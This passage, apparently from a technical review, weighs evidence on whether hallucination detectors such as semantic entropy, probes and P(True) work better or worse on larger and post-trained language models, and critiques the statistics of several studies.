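On the pessimistic view, a larger model has learned more facts and so avoids many of a smaller model's mistakes, but those may be the ones that were easiest to detect. Suppose a model sometimes gives Australia's capital as Canberra and sometimes as Sydney. Asking it twice may reveal the inconsistency, and learning slightly more is enough to make it answer Canberra every time. A model that has firmly learned "Sydney" repeats the same wrong answer, and it is less clear that making it larger would help. If scaling mostly removes the inconsistent errors, a detector can score worse on a larger model even though it detects each kind of error as well as before.

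### Models trained on known facts

Hron and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this with the models they had trained from scratch on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, such as the tracks on albums and people's dates of birth. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Each fact appears only once per pass through the data, and many can't be worked out from the others, so a model has to memorise them. To test a model, the researchers gave it a subject and a predicate and let it fill in the object.

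Larger models trained for longer made fewer mistakes, but even on the smallest version of the dataset, the best model still got about 5% of its training facts wrong, or 1.5% if it always chose its most likely token. Reaching 5% took a model about ten times the size given by the usual rule for splitting training compute between model size and data.

Hron and colleagues then trained a separate detector for each language model. They had each model complete every subject-predicate pair in its training set five times, labelled each completion right or wrong, and trained the detector on 90% of the results. The simpler detectors add a new output layer to the frozen language model, much like a linear probe. The stronger ones start as a copy of the language model and adjust all its weights, so a larger language model has a larger detector. Some detectors classified the completed fact as right or wrong,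 while others were trained to find the first wrong token.

The stronger detectors' AUC-PR fell as the language models improved. It was highest for the smallest models, which made the most mistakes, and lowest for the largest. Hron and colleagues concluded that hallucinations are harder to detect in more powerful language models.

The trouble is that AUC-PR falls when errors become rarer, even if the detector is just as good. Hron and colleagues state the opposite in a figure caption, where they recommend AUC-PR because it supposedly doesn't depend on the hallucination rate. A made-up detector shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that, at whatever cutoff catches a share $r$ of the wrong answers, it also flags a share $r^9$ of the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.90 whatever the error rate. If $q$ is the error rate, its AUC-PR is

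$$\int_0^1 \frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,r^{8}}\,dr,$$

which comes to 0.92 when half the answers are wrong, 0.70 when 5% are wrong and 0.58 when 1% are wrong. Rarity alone could therefore produce a large fall like the one that Hron and colleagues take as evidence of harder errors.

The appendix doesn't resolve this. It plots AUC-PR against model size and against the layer that the detector reads, but gives no AUROC and no results on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Hron and colleagues acknowledge among their limitations that the imbalance strongly affected their detectors and that they didn't try to adjust for it. They could do so with the data they have. If a detector has precision $p$ and recall $r$ at some cutoff, the share of right answers it flags is

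$$r\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

so anyone with the precision–recall curves and the error rates could convert them into AUROCs.

So far, the evidence supports only a practical version of the claim. Running these detectors on a larger model's unfiltered output gives a worse trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, and using a larger detector doesn't make up for it. But the study doesn't show that the remaining errors look more like right answers than the earlier ones did.

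The setting also leaves out learned misconceptions, the errors that matter most to the pessimistic argument. The training data contained no wrong answers, so these models could only err by failing to remember a fact. They were also tiny by current standards and had no post-training.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues examined which errors disappear as models grow. They tested nine instruction-tuned models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science question set. When a model answered incorrectly, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

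Inconsistent errors fell sharply with model size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. For example, if a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, a large model gets 16 wrong, and each makes 8 self-consistent errors, the self-consistent share rises from 20% to 50%.

The exact counts depend on how the samples were drawn. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time has a 46% chance of appearing in all 15 samples, and one given 99% of the time has an 86% chance. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a low temperature (0.5), which makes a model's less likely answers even rarer. Anything that concentrates a model's probability on one answer will therefore raise these counts, and post-training may do this as well as size.

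Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If some of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date, a model that knows the truth will give the same answer in every sample and be marked wrong each time, and making the model larger won't remove such cases. The number of self-consistent errors they cause would stay level as models grow, much like the pattern in the data. Tan and colleagues compared 300 of their automatic labels with human annotation and found one disagreement. This is good evidence that the software marked answers properly, but it may not reveal mistakes in the key itself.

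They then tested detectors on four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they built two test sets with the same number of errors, one in which every error was self-consistent and one in which every error was inconsistent. The first two columns of figures below are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA. The last two are calculated from those AUROCs for hypothetical mixtures of the two kinds of error.

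| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | 20% self-consistent | 50% self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Average token probability | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Semantic entropy is among the best signals for detecting inconsistent errors but the worst for detecting self-consistent ones. It scores slightly below chance on self-consistent errors because the model's answers vary on some questions it gets right. Those correct answers therefore have higher entropy than wrong answers the model gives every time.

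Probes lose less. Across the four models and two datasets, the gap between the two kinds of error was 0.33 to 0.47 for semantic entropy, but only 0.06 to 0.14 for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. For probes tested on the other dataset, it was 0.08 to 0.18. Hidden states therefore contain some information about errors that sampling can't reveal, though less than they contain about unstable errors. (Adding the hidden states of a second model narrows the gap further in most cases.)

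### When the mix of errors changes

The last two columns of the table follow from the definition of AUROC. If a share $s$ of the errors is self-consistent, a randomly chosen wrong answer is self-consistent with probability $s$, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$A = s\,A_{\text{self-consistent}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{inconsistent}}$$

With the figures for semantic entropy, raising $s$ from 20% to 50% lowers the overall AUROC from $0.2 \times 0.44 + 0.8 \times 0.91 \approx 0.81$ to $0.5 \times 0.44 + 0.5 \times 0.91 \approx 0.67$, even though the method separates each kind of error from right answers as well as before. Unlike the fall in AUC-PR, this fall does not depend on how rare errors are.

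The ranking of methods changes too. P(True) and semantic entropy perform about equally when 20% of errors are self-consistent, but P(True) is ahead by 0.10 when half are. Someone who compared the two on a small model with mostly unstable errors could easily pick the one that will do worse on a large model.

Self-consistent errors also limit how well a detector can score if it relies only on the dispersion of samples. At best, such an error ties with a right answer, because both have zero dispersion, and a tie counts as half a success. If $s$ is the share of errors that are self-consistent, the detector can't score above about $1 - s/2$, however good its sampling and grouping are. The limit is 0.90 if a fifth of the errors are self-consistent and 0.75 if half are.

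This calculation is only an illustration, because the shares of 20% and 50% are hypothetical. It also assumes that right answers are similar in both test sets and that the AUROC for each kind of error stays the same as models grow. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy's two scores barely differed between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, but Tan and colleagues didn't test detectors on anything larger. A larger model may give its right answers more consistently, which would raise the score for inconsistent errors.

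Direct measurements at 70 billion parameters gave conflicting results. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy's AUROC barely changed with model size, but Obeso and colleagues found that it fell by 0.10 on TriviaQA. A changing mix of errors could explain that fall, but neither team reported what share of the errors was self-consistent.

### Inventions that lead to more inventions

In a long answer, an early mistake can also lead to later ones. A model that has placed a scientist at the wrong university may then invent a supervisor there, and the invention is consistent with the text so far. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this problem gets worse as models grow, and that measures of the model's own uncertainty tend to miss the later errors.

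Chakrabarti had models write long factual answers. Claude, Anthropic's model, split the answers into separate claims and used web searches to mark each one as supported or unsupported. The next step was to compare how often a claim was unsupported depending on the claim just before it. Some topics are simply harder than others, so the main comparison uses only answers that contain both kinds of claim. It covers four Qwen3 models:

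| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The ratio rises steadily, which Chakrabarti reads as stronger compounding in larger models. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, however, it rises mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. The difference in percentage points hardly moves across these three models, and in each of them the odds of an unsupported claim are 2.3 to 2.4 times higher after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. These figures show a clear change between the smallest model and the others, but little after that.

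Chakrabarti's claim that larger models' answers deteriorate more as they go on also depends on whether the increase in errors is measured in relative terms or percentage points. On a set of open-ended factual prompts, 63% of claims at the start of an answer were wrong for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 11% for the 32-billion one. By the end of the answer, the error rate had risen by 14% for the smallest model and 153% for the largest in relative terms, or by roughly 9 and 17 percentage points. The four models in between rose by 15 to 23 points. A larger share of the larger models' errors therefore comes late in the answer, even though their answers don't deteriorate much faster, and testing a detector only on short answers would leave those late errors out.

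It is also hard to tell from the ratios whether one invention causes the next. Suppose that half the answers are on hard topics, where 80% of claims are wrong, and half are on easy topics, where 20% are. Suppose also that within each answer, whether a claim is wrong doesn't depend on the claim before it. Across all the answers, a claim after a wrong one would be wrong 68% of the time, and a claim after a right one 32% of the time, a ratio of 2.1 even though no error causes another. Using only answers that contain both right and wrong claims doesn't solve this problem, because most answers in the example would contain both.

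### Semantic entropy on the later inventions

Chakrabarti also measured semantic entropy on the first unsupported claim in each answer and on the unsupported claims that came directly after it. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the follow-on claims in all four models. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. A detector with a fixed cutoff would probably flag a smaller share of the follow-on claims, and there were nearly four times as many of these as first claims.

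This doesn't show that detection gets worse, because Chakrabarti gives no corresponding figures for supported claims. If semantic entropy also falls on supported claims later in an answer, a detector could separate them from unsupported ones as well as it does earlier. Comparing AUROC for early and late claims would show whether detection gets worse.

Chakrabarti's adaptation of semantic entropy to long answers could also produce low scores. For each claim, software sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt into those that imply the claim, contradict it or do neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups. If the model invents a supervisor that none of the other answers mention, all 25 go into the "neither" group and the entropy is zero. This probably happens often with follow-on inventions, because they depend on details that other answers may not share. SelfCheckGPT treats a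 lack of support in other samples as a warning sign, so it might do better on these claims.

Follow-on claims make up a smaller share of the unsupported claims in this comparison for Qwen3-8B (69%) than for the smallest model (86%). If follow-on claims are harder to detect, this change alone should make detection easier as models grow. But average semantic entropy was lower in Qwen3-8B than in the smallest model for both first and follow-on errors, so a cutoff chosen on the small model would probably miss more errors of both kinds on Qwen3-8B.

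### Comparison with a stronger model

Chakrabarti's explanation for the drop in semantic entropy relies on a second, stronger model as a reference, usually a larger one from the same family. At each point in the text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token $x$. The disagreement about a token is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x),$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model under test and $p_O$ the one from the reference. Averaged over the tokens that the tested model might choose, $\delta$ gives the overall gap between the two models (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how unevenly the disagreement is spread over the candidates. The average of $\delta^2$ is the squared gap plus the variance.

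Suppose the tested model gives two candidate names a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then $\delta$ is −0.59 for the first name and 1.61 for the second, with an average of 0.51 and a variance of 1.21. The tested model picks each name half the time, although the second is unlikely under the reference.

In the Qwen3 models, the tested model's own entropy and its disagreement with the reference both jump at the first unsupported claim. The entropy then falls halfway back within one token, while the standard deviation of the disagreement takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens. Chakrabarti interprets this to mean that once the model has written an invented detail, it can continue fluently and with little uncertainty, even though the reference still disagrees with it. The variance of the disagreement can't be computed from the tested model's probabilities alone, and Chakrabarti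 concludes that detectors based on those probabilities can't detect it.

That conclusion is too strong, because a quantity that can't be computed from a model's output may still be predictable from it. Every detector that doesn't look things up relies on such prediction, since the truth of a claim can't be computed from the output either. In Chakrabarti's own results, the two rise together at the first error.

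The comparison also becomes harder to interpret as the tested model becomes more like the reference. Chakrabarti reports that variance's share of the average $\delta^2$ rises from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion, with Qwen3-32B as the reference. But this share would eventually rise for any two models that became more alike. When two probability distributions are close, the gap is about half the variance, so the squared gap shrinks much faster. If the variance is 0.1, for example, the gap is about 0.05 and its square is 0.0025, so the variance makes up 98% of the total. The rise from 31% to 49% may therefore show only that the 14-billion-parameter model resembles the 32-billion one more than the 1.7-billion one does.

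For a frontier model, there may be no stronger model to use as a reference. A sibling model may also share its misconceptions, so the two would disagree little where both are wrong. Chakrabarti repeated the analysis of first errors with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from another company, and found a broadly similar pattern, but only for tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. The ratios in the table and the semantic entropy figures don't have this weakness, because they rely on web searches, not on the reference model.

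Chakrabarti also used the reference in a causal experiment. Wherever the reference gave a high probability to a token that the tested model underrated, a program adjusted the tested model's next-token probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the gap fixed. With the best of several settings for each model, chosen after seeing the results, this removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, across six models from three families. The adjustment also depends on the reference's probability for each candidate token, so it may work partly by passing on information from the reference.

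A second version made the adjustment only in the gap between two consecutive unsupported claims, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Chakrabarti had selected cases in which the second claim was unsupported, so any change that led the model to write something else would have prevented some of these errors. In the earlier table, Qwen3-8B's next claim was supported half the time even after an unsupported one. The adjustment prevented 33% to 39% of the second errors in that model, and generating the text again without it might have prevented as many. A control that disturbed the text without using the reference would help to show whether the reference made a difference or any disturbance would have had the same effect.

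### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They started with questions that a model consistently answered correctly. They then put the same questions after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept those that the model now got wrong.

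They used three measures of certainty to decide which of these mistakes were confident: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. Between 10% and 40% of the mistakes fell on the confident side of the cutoff. Many of these recurred under a different introduction, more often than chance would predict, so they weren't just noise. *HACK* (2025), a later paper on the same phenomenon, calls it "certainty misalignment".

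Sampling the same prompt again would miss many of these errors, but asking the question plainly would expose them, since the model knows the answer. They differ from misconceptions that a model repeats however the question is asked. The 10% to 40% figure also covers only errors on questions the model had shown it knew the answer to, under introductions designed to cause mistakes, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary use.

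The evidence on size is limited. Simhi and colleagues compared Gemma-2-27B with Gemma-2-9B and found that the larger model was about as certain of its mistakes, or slightly more so. This shows that the problem persists at 27 billion parameters, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish a trend. Instruction-tuned models were more certain of their mistakes than base models, and this difference was clearer than the one between sizes.

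### Errors that people miss

People who check a model's answers can miss errors too. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. They sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which includes refusals and text that doesn't answer the question. The tasks included addition, anagrams, geography and science questions.

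Early models often failed by producing something that wasn't an answer, which anyone would notice. In later models, plausible wrong answers largely replaced this avoidance, which almost disappeared in GPT-4. Further training with instructions and human feedback accounts for much of the change, but size mattered too. Among LLaMA, BLOOM and the GPT models without instruction training, those trained with more computation had a larger share of failures that were wrong answers rather than avoidance, which made their failures harder to notice.

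Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they recognised as difficult. They came close to reliably catching errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because people can check those quickly. Futurism reported that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers.

This part of the study doesn't show that people find larger models' errors harder to spot, because it breaks down results by question difficulty rather than model size. Most participants were non-experts, and a specialist checking answers in their own field might do better. The models are now old, and none used the longer reasoning or outside tools that are common today.

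Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) also raises the possibility that people will stop checking facts once AI is right often enough. They could then miss more errors even if the remaining ones were no harder to recognise than the old ones.

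## The case that size matters less than model family, method and task

The third view is that there is no single trend with model size, whereas the optimistic and pessimistic views both predict one. Performance often differs more between two detectors on the same model than between a small and a large model with the same detector, and a result from one model family or kind of question may not hold for another. If this view is right, developers can infer little from a model's size about which detector will work on it, and they have to test each model separately.

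### Seventeen models reading the same text

The widest comparison is *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers labelled each of the 18,785 meaningful words and phrases in 157 ChatGPT-written biographies as right or wrong, and 15% were wrong. They then ran the biographies through 17 open models, from phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) to Mixtral-8x22B (about 141 billion), and computed five uncertainty scores from the probabilities each model assigned to ChatGPT's words.

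Two of the scores are the token likelihood and entropy described earlier. Claim-conditioned probability counts only alternative tokens that would preserve or contradict the meaning. SAR gives more weight to words whose removal changes the sentence's meaning. Focus uses only keywords such as names and numbers, corrects for how common each word is, and carries over uncertainty from earlier words the model attended to.

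| Score | Lowest AUROC of 17 models | Highest | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.541 | 0.619 | 0.568 | 0.574 |
| Entropy | 0.543 | 0.656 | 0.571 | 0.567 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| SAR | 0.653 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Focus | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.779 |

Focus on its worst model beats every other score on its best model. Size made very little difference. Six families had two sizes each, which gives 30 comparisons across the five scores, and the larger model did worse in 20 of them and better in 8. Only one change was bigger than 0.014: Focus rose from 0.744 to 0.780 between the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. (Yeh and colleagues' text describes this as an AUROC gain of 0.12, but in their tables that is the gain in AUC-PR.)

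This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the third view needs, because none of the 17 models wrote the text. They all read the same errors, so the study can't test the pessimistic argument that larger models make different errors. It also provides little evidence about the optimistic argument, which concerns hidden states. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) used the reading models' internal activity and found a similarly small effect of size. AUROC varied by only 2.3 points over an 18-fold range of sizes, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters beat Llama-3-8B. But these models were also reading text from other models.

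*HalluScan* (2026) reports a gap of 23 points between detection methods and 11 between models, and concludes that the choice of method matters most. This is a slightly odd test, because both gaps depend on which methods and models the researchers included. The worst method scored 0.454, which is below chance, and including it makes the choice of method look more important. The four models had only 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and adding a much larger one might have made size look more important too.

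### Different signals have different trends

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 open models on their own answers to questions about images. The models came in three sizes from each of four model lines and ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. At first sight, the results support the third view, because average AUROC varied more across methods (0.59 to 0.74) than across models (0.67 to 0.75).

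But each model's average combines three methods, which largely hid the effect of size on one of them, P(True). Its score rose from 0.66 in the smallest models to 0.71 in the middle ones and 0.75 in the largest. Kernel language entropy, a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups, stayed between 0.73 and 0.75, and token entropy stayed between 0.67 and 0.68.

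In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on a difficult multiple-choice exam and also found mixed trends. Token probabilities and stated numerical confidence generally separated right from wrong answers better in larger models. The Qwen3 series showed the same pattern from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, although the gains levelled off and the smallest models were often close to guessing.

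A third signal, hedging words such as "probably", partly showed the opposite pattern. Small models often failed to follow the instructions. The model that judged the hedging rated those replies as uncertain, and many of the replies were wrong. So the detector scored well on small models partly because it flagged malformed replies, which become rarer as models get better at following instructions.

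These results count against the strong claim that size is unimportant, but they support the claim that there is no single trend. As models get larger, a signal can improve, stay flat or get worse depending on what it measures. The effect of size on the same signal can also differ between model families. *Probabilities Are All You Need* (2025) reports better uncertainty estimates from Gemma-2B than from Gemma-7B, but in another family the larger model does better.

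The task matters too. In Seifi and colleagues' experiments, the best method depended on the length of the answer:

| Method | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy works on short answers because one or two tokens decide whether the answer is right, but no single token's entropy indicates much about whether a long one is correct. Sampling is less useful on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples fell into only about two groups on average, so there was little dispersion to measure.

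The settings can matter as much as the method. On short answers, token entropy scored 0.62 when computed at the low temperature used for the answers (0.1) and 0.75 when computed in a second pass at temperature 1. That difference is larger than P(True)'s gain from the smallest models to the largest.

The claim that method matters more than model also depends on using AUROC. Seifi and colleagues calculated the share of questions a model could answer with at most 20% of its answers wrong. This share ranged from 0.20 to 0.61 across models and from 0.17 to 0.46 across methods. For someone deciding how much work to give a model, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of method, because a more accurate model has fewer errors to filter out.

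### Wrong tool calls

Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) make the most specific claim that the best detector changes with size, in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* An AI agent uses other software by writing a tool call, a line of structured text with a function name and its arguments. A call to transfer money can have the right format but the wrong account number, and the software may carry it out before anyone checks it. Noël and colleagues had seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters write tool calls, and counted any that didn't match the reference as wrong.

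They report that token probability and agreement among five samples were close to chance, at 0.51 to 0.62. However, their table covers only five of the models and includes some exceptions. In Gemma (2 billion parameters), samples agreed more when the call was wrong, so treating agreement as a sign of correctness gave an AUROC of 0.18, far worse than guessing.

Three trained detectors did much better. One is a probe that reads the hidden states at the function name, the arguments and the end of the call. The other two use attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. Noël and colleagues treat the tokens as points in a network linked by these weights, and compute five numbers per layer that describe its structure. One of these numbers, the Fiedler value, is close to zero when the network is almost split into separate pieces. The layer-by-layer detector gives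 the numbers from every layer to a set of decision trees. The aggregating detector summarises each number across the layers, for example by its mean and slope, and then applies logistic regression.

| Model | Hidden-state probe | Layer-by-layer attention | Aggregated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma (2B) | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
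| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues recommend layer-by-layer attention for models up to 3 billion parameters, aggregated attention at 8 billion, and layer-by-layer attention again at 14 billion and above. The table only weakly supports this rule, because the hidden-state probe ranked first in four of the five models below 4 billion parameters, and the recommendations for 8 and 14 billion are based on one model each.

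The leads are also small compared with the noise. On Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval is 0.831 to 0.935 for aggregated attention and 0.778 to 0.911 for the probe. The difference could still be real even though the intervals overlap. The detectors scored the same calls, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but Noël and colleagues don't report one. On a harder set of calls, layer-by-layer attention led the probe by 0.16 on Llama-3.1-8B and was level with it on Llama-3.2-3B. This is some sign that the lead really differs between the two models, although the intervals overlapped there as well.

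A second experiment used only the three Llama models, with about 437 examples for each. The hidden-state probe came first at every size, with AUROCs of 0.886, 0.919 and 0.916. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.068 higher than in the main experiment, more than the 0.040 by which it had trailed aggregated attention there. Layer-by-layer attention on the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 0.918 to 0.570. Noël and colleagues attribute the low attention scores to using only eight layers. If so, this design choice affected scores far more than model size did in the main table.

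The better evidence for the third view is the detector's score of 0.432 on Phi-4 Mini. The interval is 0.327 to 0.543, so noise can't explain the gap between this score and the 0.85 or more that the detector reached on every other model. Noël and colleagues attribute the failure to grouped-query attention, a design in which attention heads share part of their computation. But they say that the Llama models use it too, and the detector worked on those. Nobody could have predicted the failure from the model's size.

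Model families don't always differ this much. Lee and colleagues found that their probe scores rose fairly steadily with model size, and they also ran two other kinds of probe on prepared text. Those probes' scores differed by at most 0.011 between Llama, Mistral and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Changes in the ranking

A fairer test of whether rankings change with model size needs more detectors and several sizes from the same family. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Its main results cover Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion. The best detector for question answering changed from the smaller model to the larger in both families, from MIND to PRISM in Llama and from SAPLMA to MIND in Qwen3. All three are small neural networks trained on hidden states, so the advice to train a probe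 would have held for all four models.

The rank correlations between the smaller and larger model, calculated from Li and colleagues' averages, show how far the whole ordering moved (1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation):

| Task | Llama, 3B and 8B | Qwen3, 8B and 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing code | 0.68 | 0.01 |

For question answering, the ranking of detection methods stays mostly the same when model size changes. It also stays mostly the same across families, with a correlation of 0.88 between the two 8-billion-parameter models. The semantic entropy probe moved the most, from 12th place in the smaller Llama model (0.658) to third in the larger one (0.810), so anyone who had tested it only on the smaller model would probably have discarded it.

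Changing the task can alter the ranking more. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ranking for question answering has a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking for mathematics but only 0.20 with the one for code. Some of this difference may be noise, because one of the two code datasets has only 164 problems and Li and colleagues used a single random seed. Many of the code scores in Qwen3 are also close together and not far above chance, so small errors could reorder them.

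The same caution applies to the reversal that Mittal and Mittal found between two 3-billion-parameter models. All four of their detectors scored between 0.856 and 0.892 on Qwen, so small changes in the scores could reorder them. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) also provides a counterexample. It compared eight detectors on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the same detector came first at all four sizes, although its lead at 8 billion was only 0.002.

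Most of these studies cover too narrow a range of model sizes to rule out a trend in detection scores. If detection error fell with size as fast as in Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen2.5, a detector scoring 0.75 at 3 billion parameters would reach about 0.80 at 8 billion, and one scoring 0.75 at 8 billion would reach about 0.78 at 14 billion. A study with test sets of 100 to 150 examples, such as the tool-call study, could easily miss such gains. Seifi and colleagues' finding that scores for sampling methods stay flat as size increases is more informative, because it holds across four model lines and up to 72 billion parameters.

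A changed ranking matters even when the average score stays the same. In the Qwen3 line of image models that Seifi and colleagues tested, kernel language entropy beat P(True) by 0.73 to 0.66 at 2 billion parameters and lost by 0.68 to 0.75 at 32 billion. The average of the two hardly moved, from 0.695 to 0.715. But keeping the small model's winner would cost 0.07 on the large model, and would mean running the model 11 times per answer instead of twice. (This was the only one of the four lines in which P(True) clearly overtook at the largest size. In the others, the two methods finished within 0.01 of each other.)

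The loss is smaller when the leading detectors are similar. In Li and colleagues' question-answering results, keeping the smaller model's best detector for the larger model would have lowered the score by about 0.04 in both families.

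## What post-training does to the spread of sampled answers

Developers post-train their models in different ways, and many of the large models that researchers test are instruction-tuned. A detector may do worse on a large assistant than on a small base model because of post-training rather than size. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version at the same size isolates the effect of post-training.

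### How preference training narrows the answers

In RLHF, developers look for a model that earns a high reward without drifting far from the model they started with. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward for that answer, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how heavily the developers penalise drift. DPO aims at the same result. Because the reward is in the exponent, a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital 60% of the time and Canberra 40%, and the reward for Sydney is 0.2 higher, perhaps because that reply reads better. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of Sydney rise from 1.5 to $1.5 \times e^{2} \approx 11$, or a probability of 92%. The chance that ten samples all say Sydney rises from 0.6% to 42%.

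If training had rewarded "Canberra", it would have concentrated probability on the right answer, and the low entropy would have correctly indicated a right answer. The harm to detection depends on how often training makes a wrong answer more likely.

A general loss of variety doesn't have to lower AUROC, because sharpening the answer distribution to the same degree on every question would leave the order of the scores unchanged. But a detector uses only a few samples, and ten samples rarely distinguish an answer with a probability of 99% from one with 99.9%. On questions where all the samples share one meaning, semantic entropy is zero, so its AUROC is 0.5.

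Unanimous answers can often be wrong. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked separately at questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. Its AUC-PR figures imply that about 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong on a set of Chinese questions and 25% on TriviaQA. (A detector that guesses at random has an AUC-PR equal to the share of the class it is looking for, which here is apparently right answers.) The paper replaced semantic entropy with a score based on logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into token probabilities. The conversion discards the overall level of the logits, which may reflect how familiar the material is. On the unanimous questions, this score reached AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.67 across two models and two datasets, so it recovered only a little of the signal.

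### Questions with only one answer

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) had models answer each of the first 200 questions of TruthfulQA ten times, with at most 40 tokens per answer, before and after post-training. To save compute, Liu put two answers in the same group if they shared enough two-character sequences, rather than checking whether they meant the same thing. Liu then counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group.

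| Model | Training | Questions with one group | Average groups per ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Full post-training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr-7B (from Mistral) | Fine-tuning and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Tulu-3-8B (from Llama) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 |
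| Tulu-3-8B (from Llama) | Fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The change is large in Qwen3-14B but small in the other models. Sampled answers all fell into one group on 5.5% of questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and on 1.0% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same as for the Qwen3 base model. Post-training therefore does not always narrow the spread of answers heavily, and heavy narrowing in one model family cannot be assumed in another.

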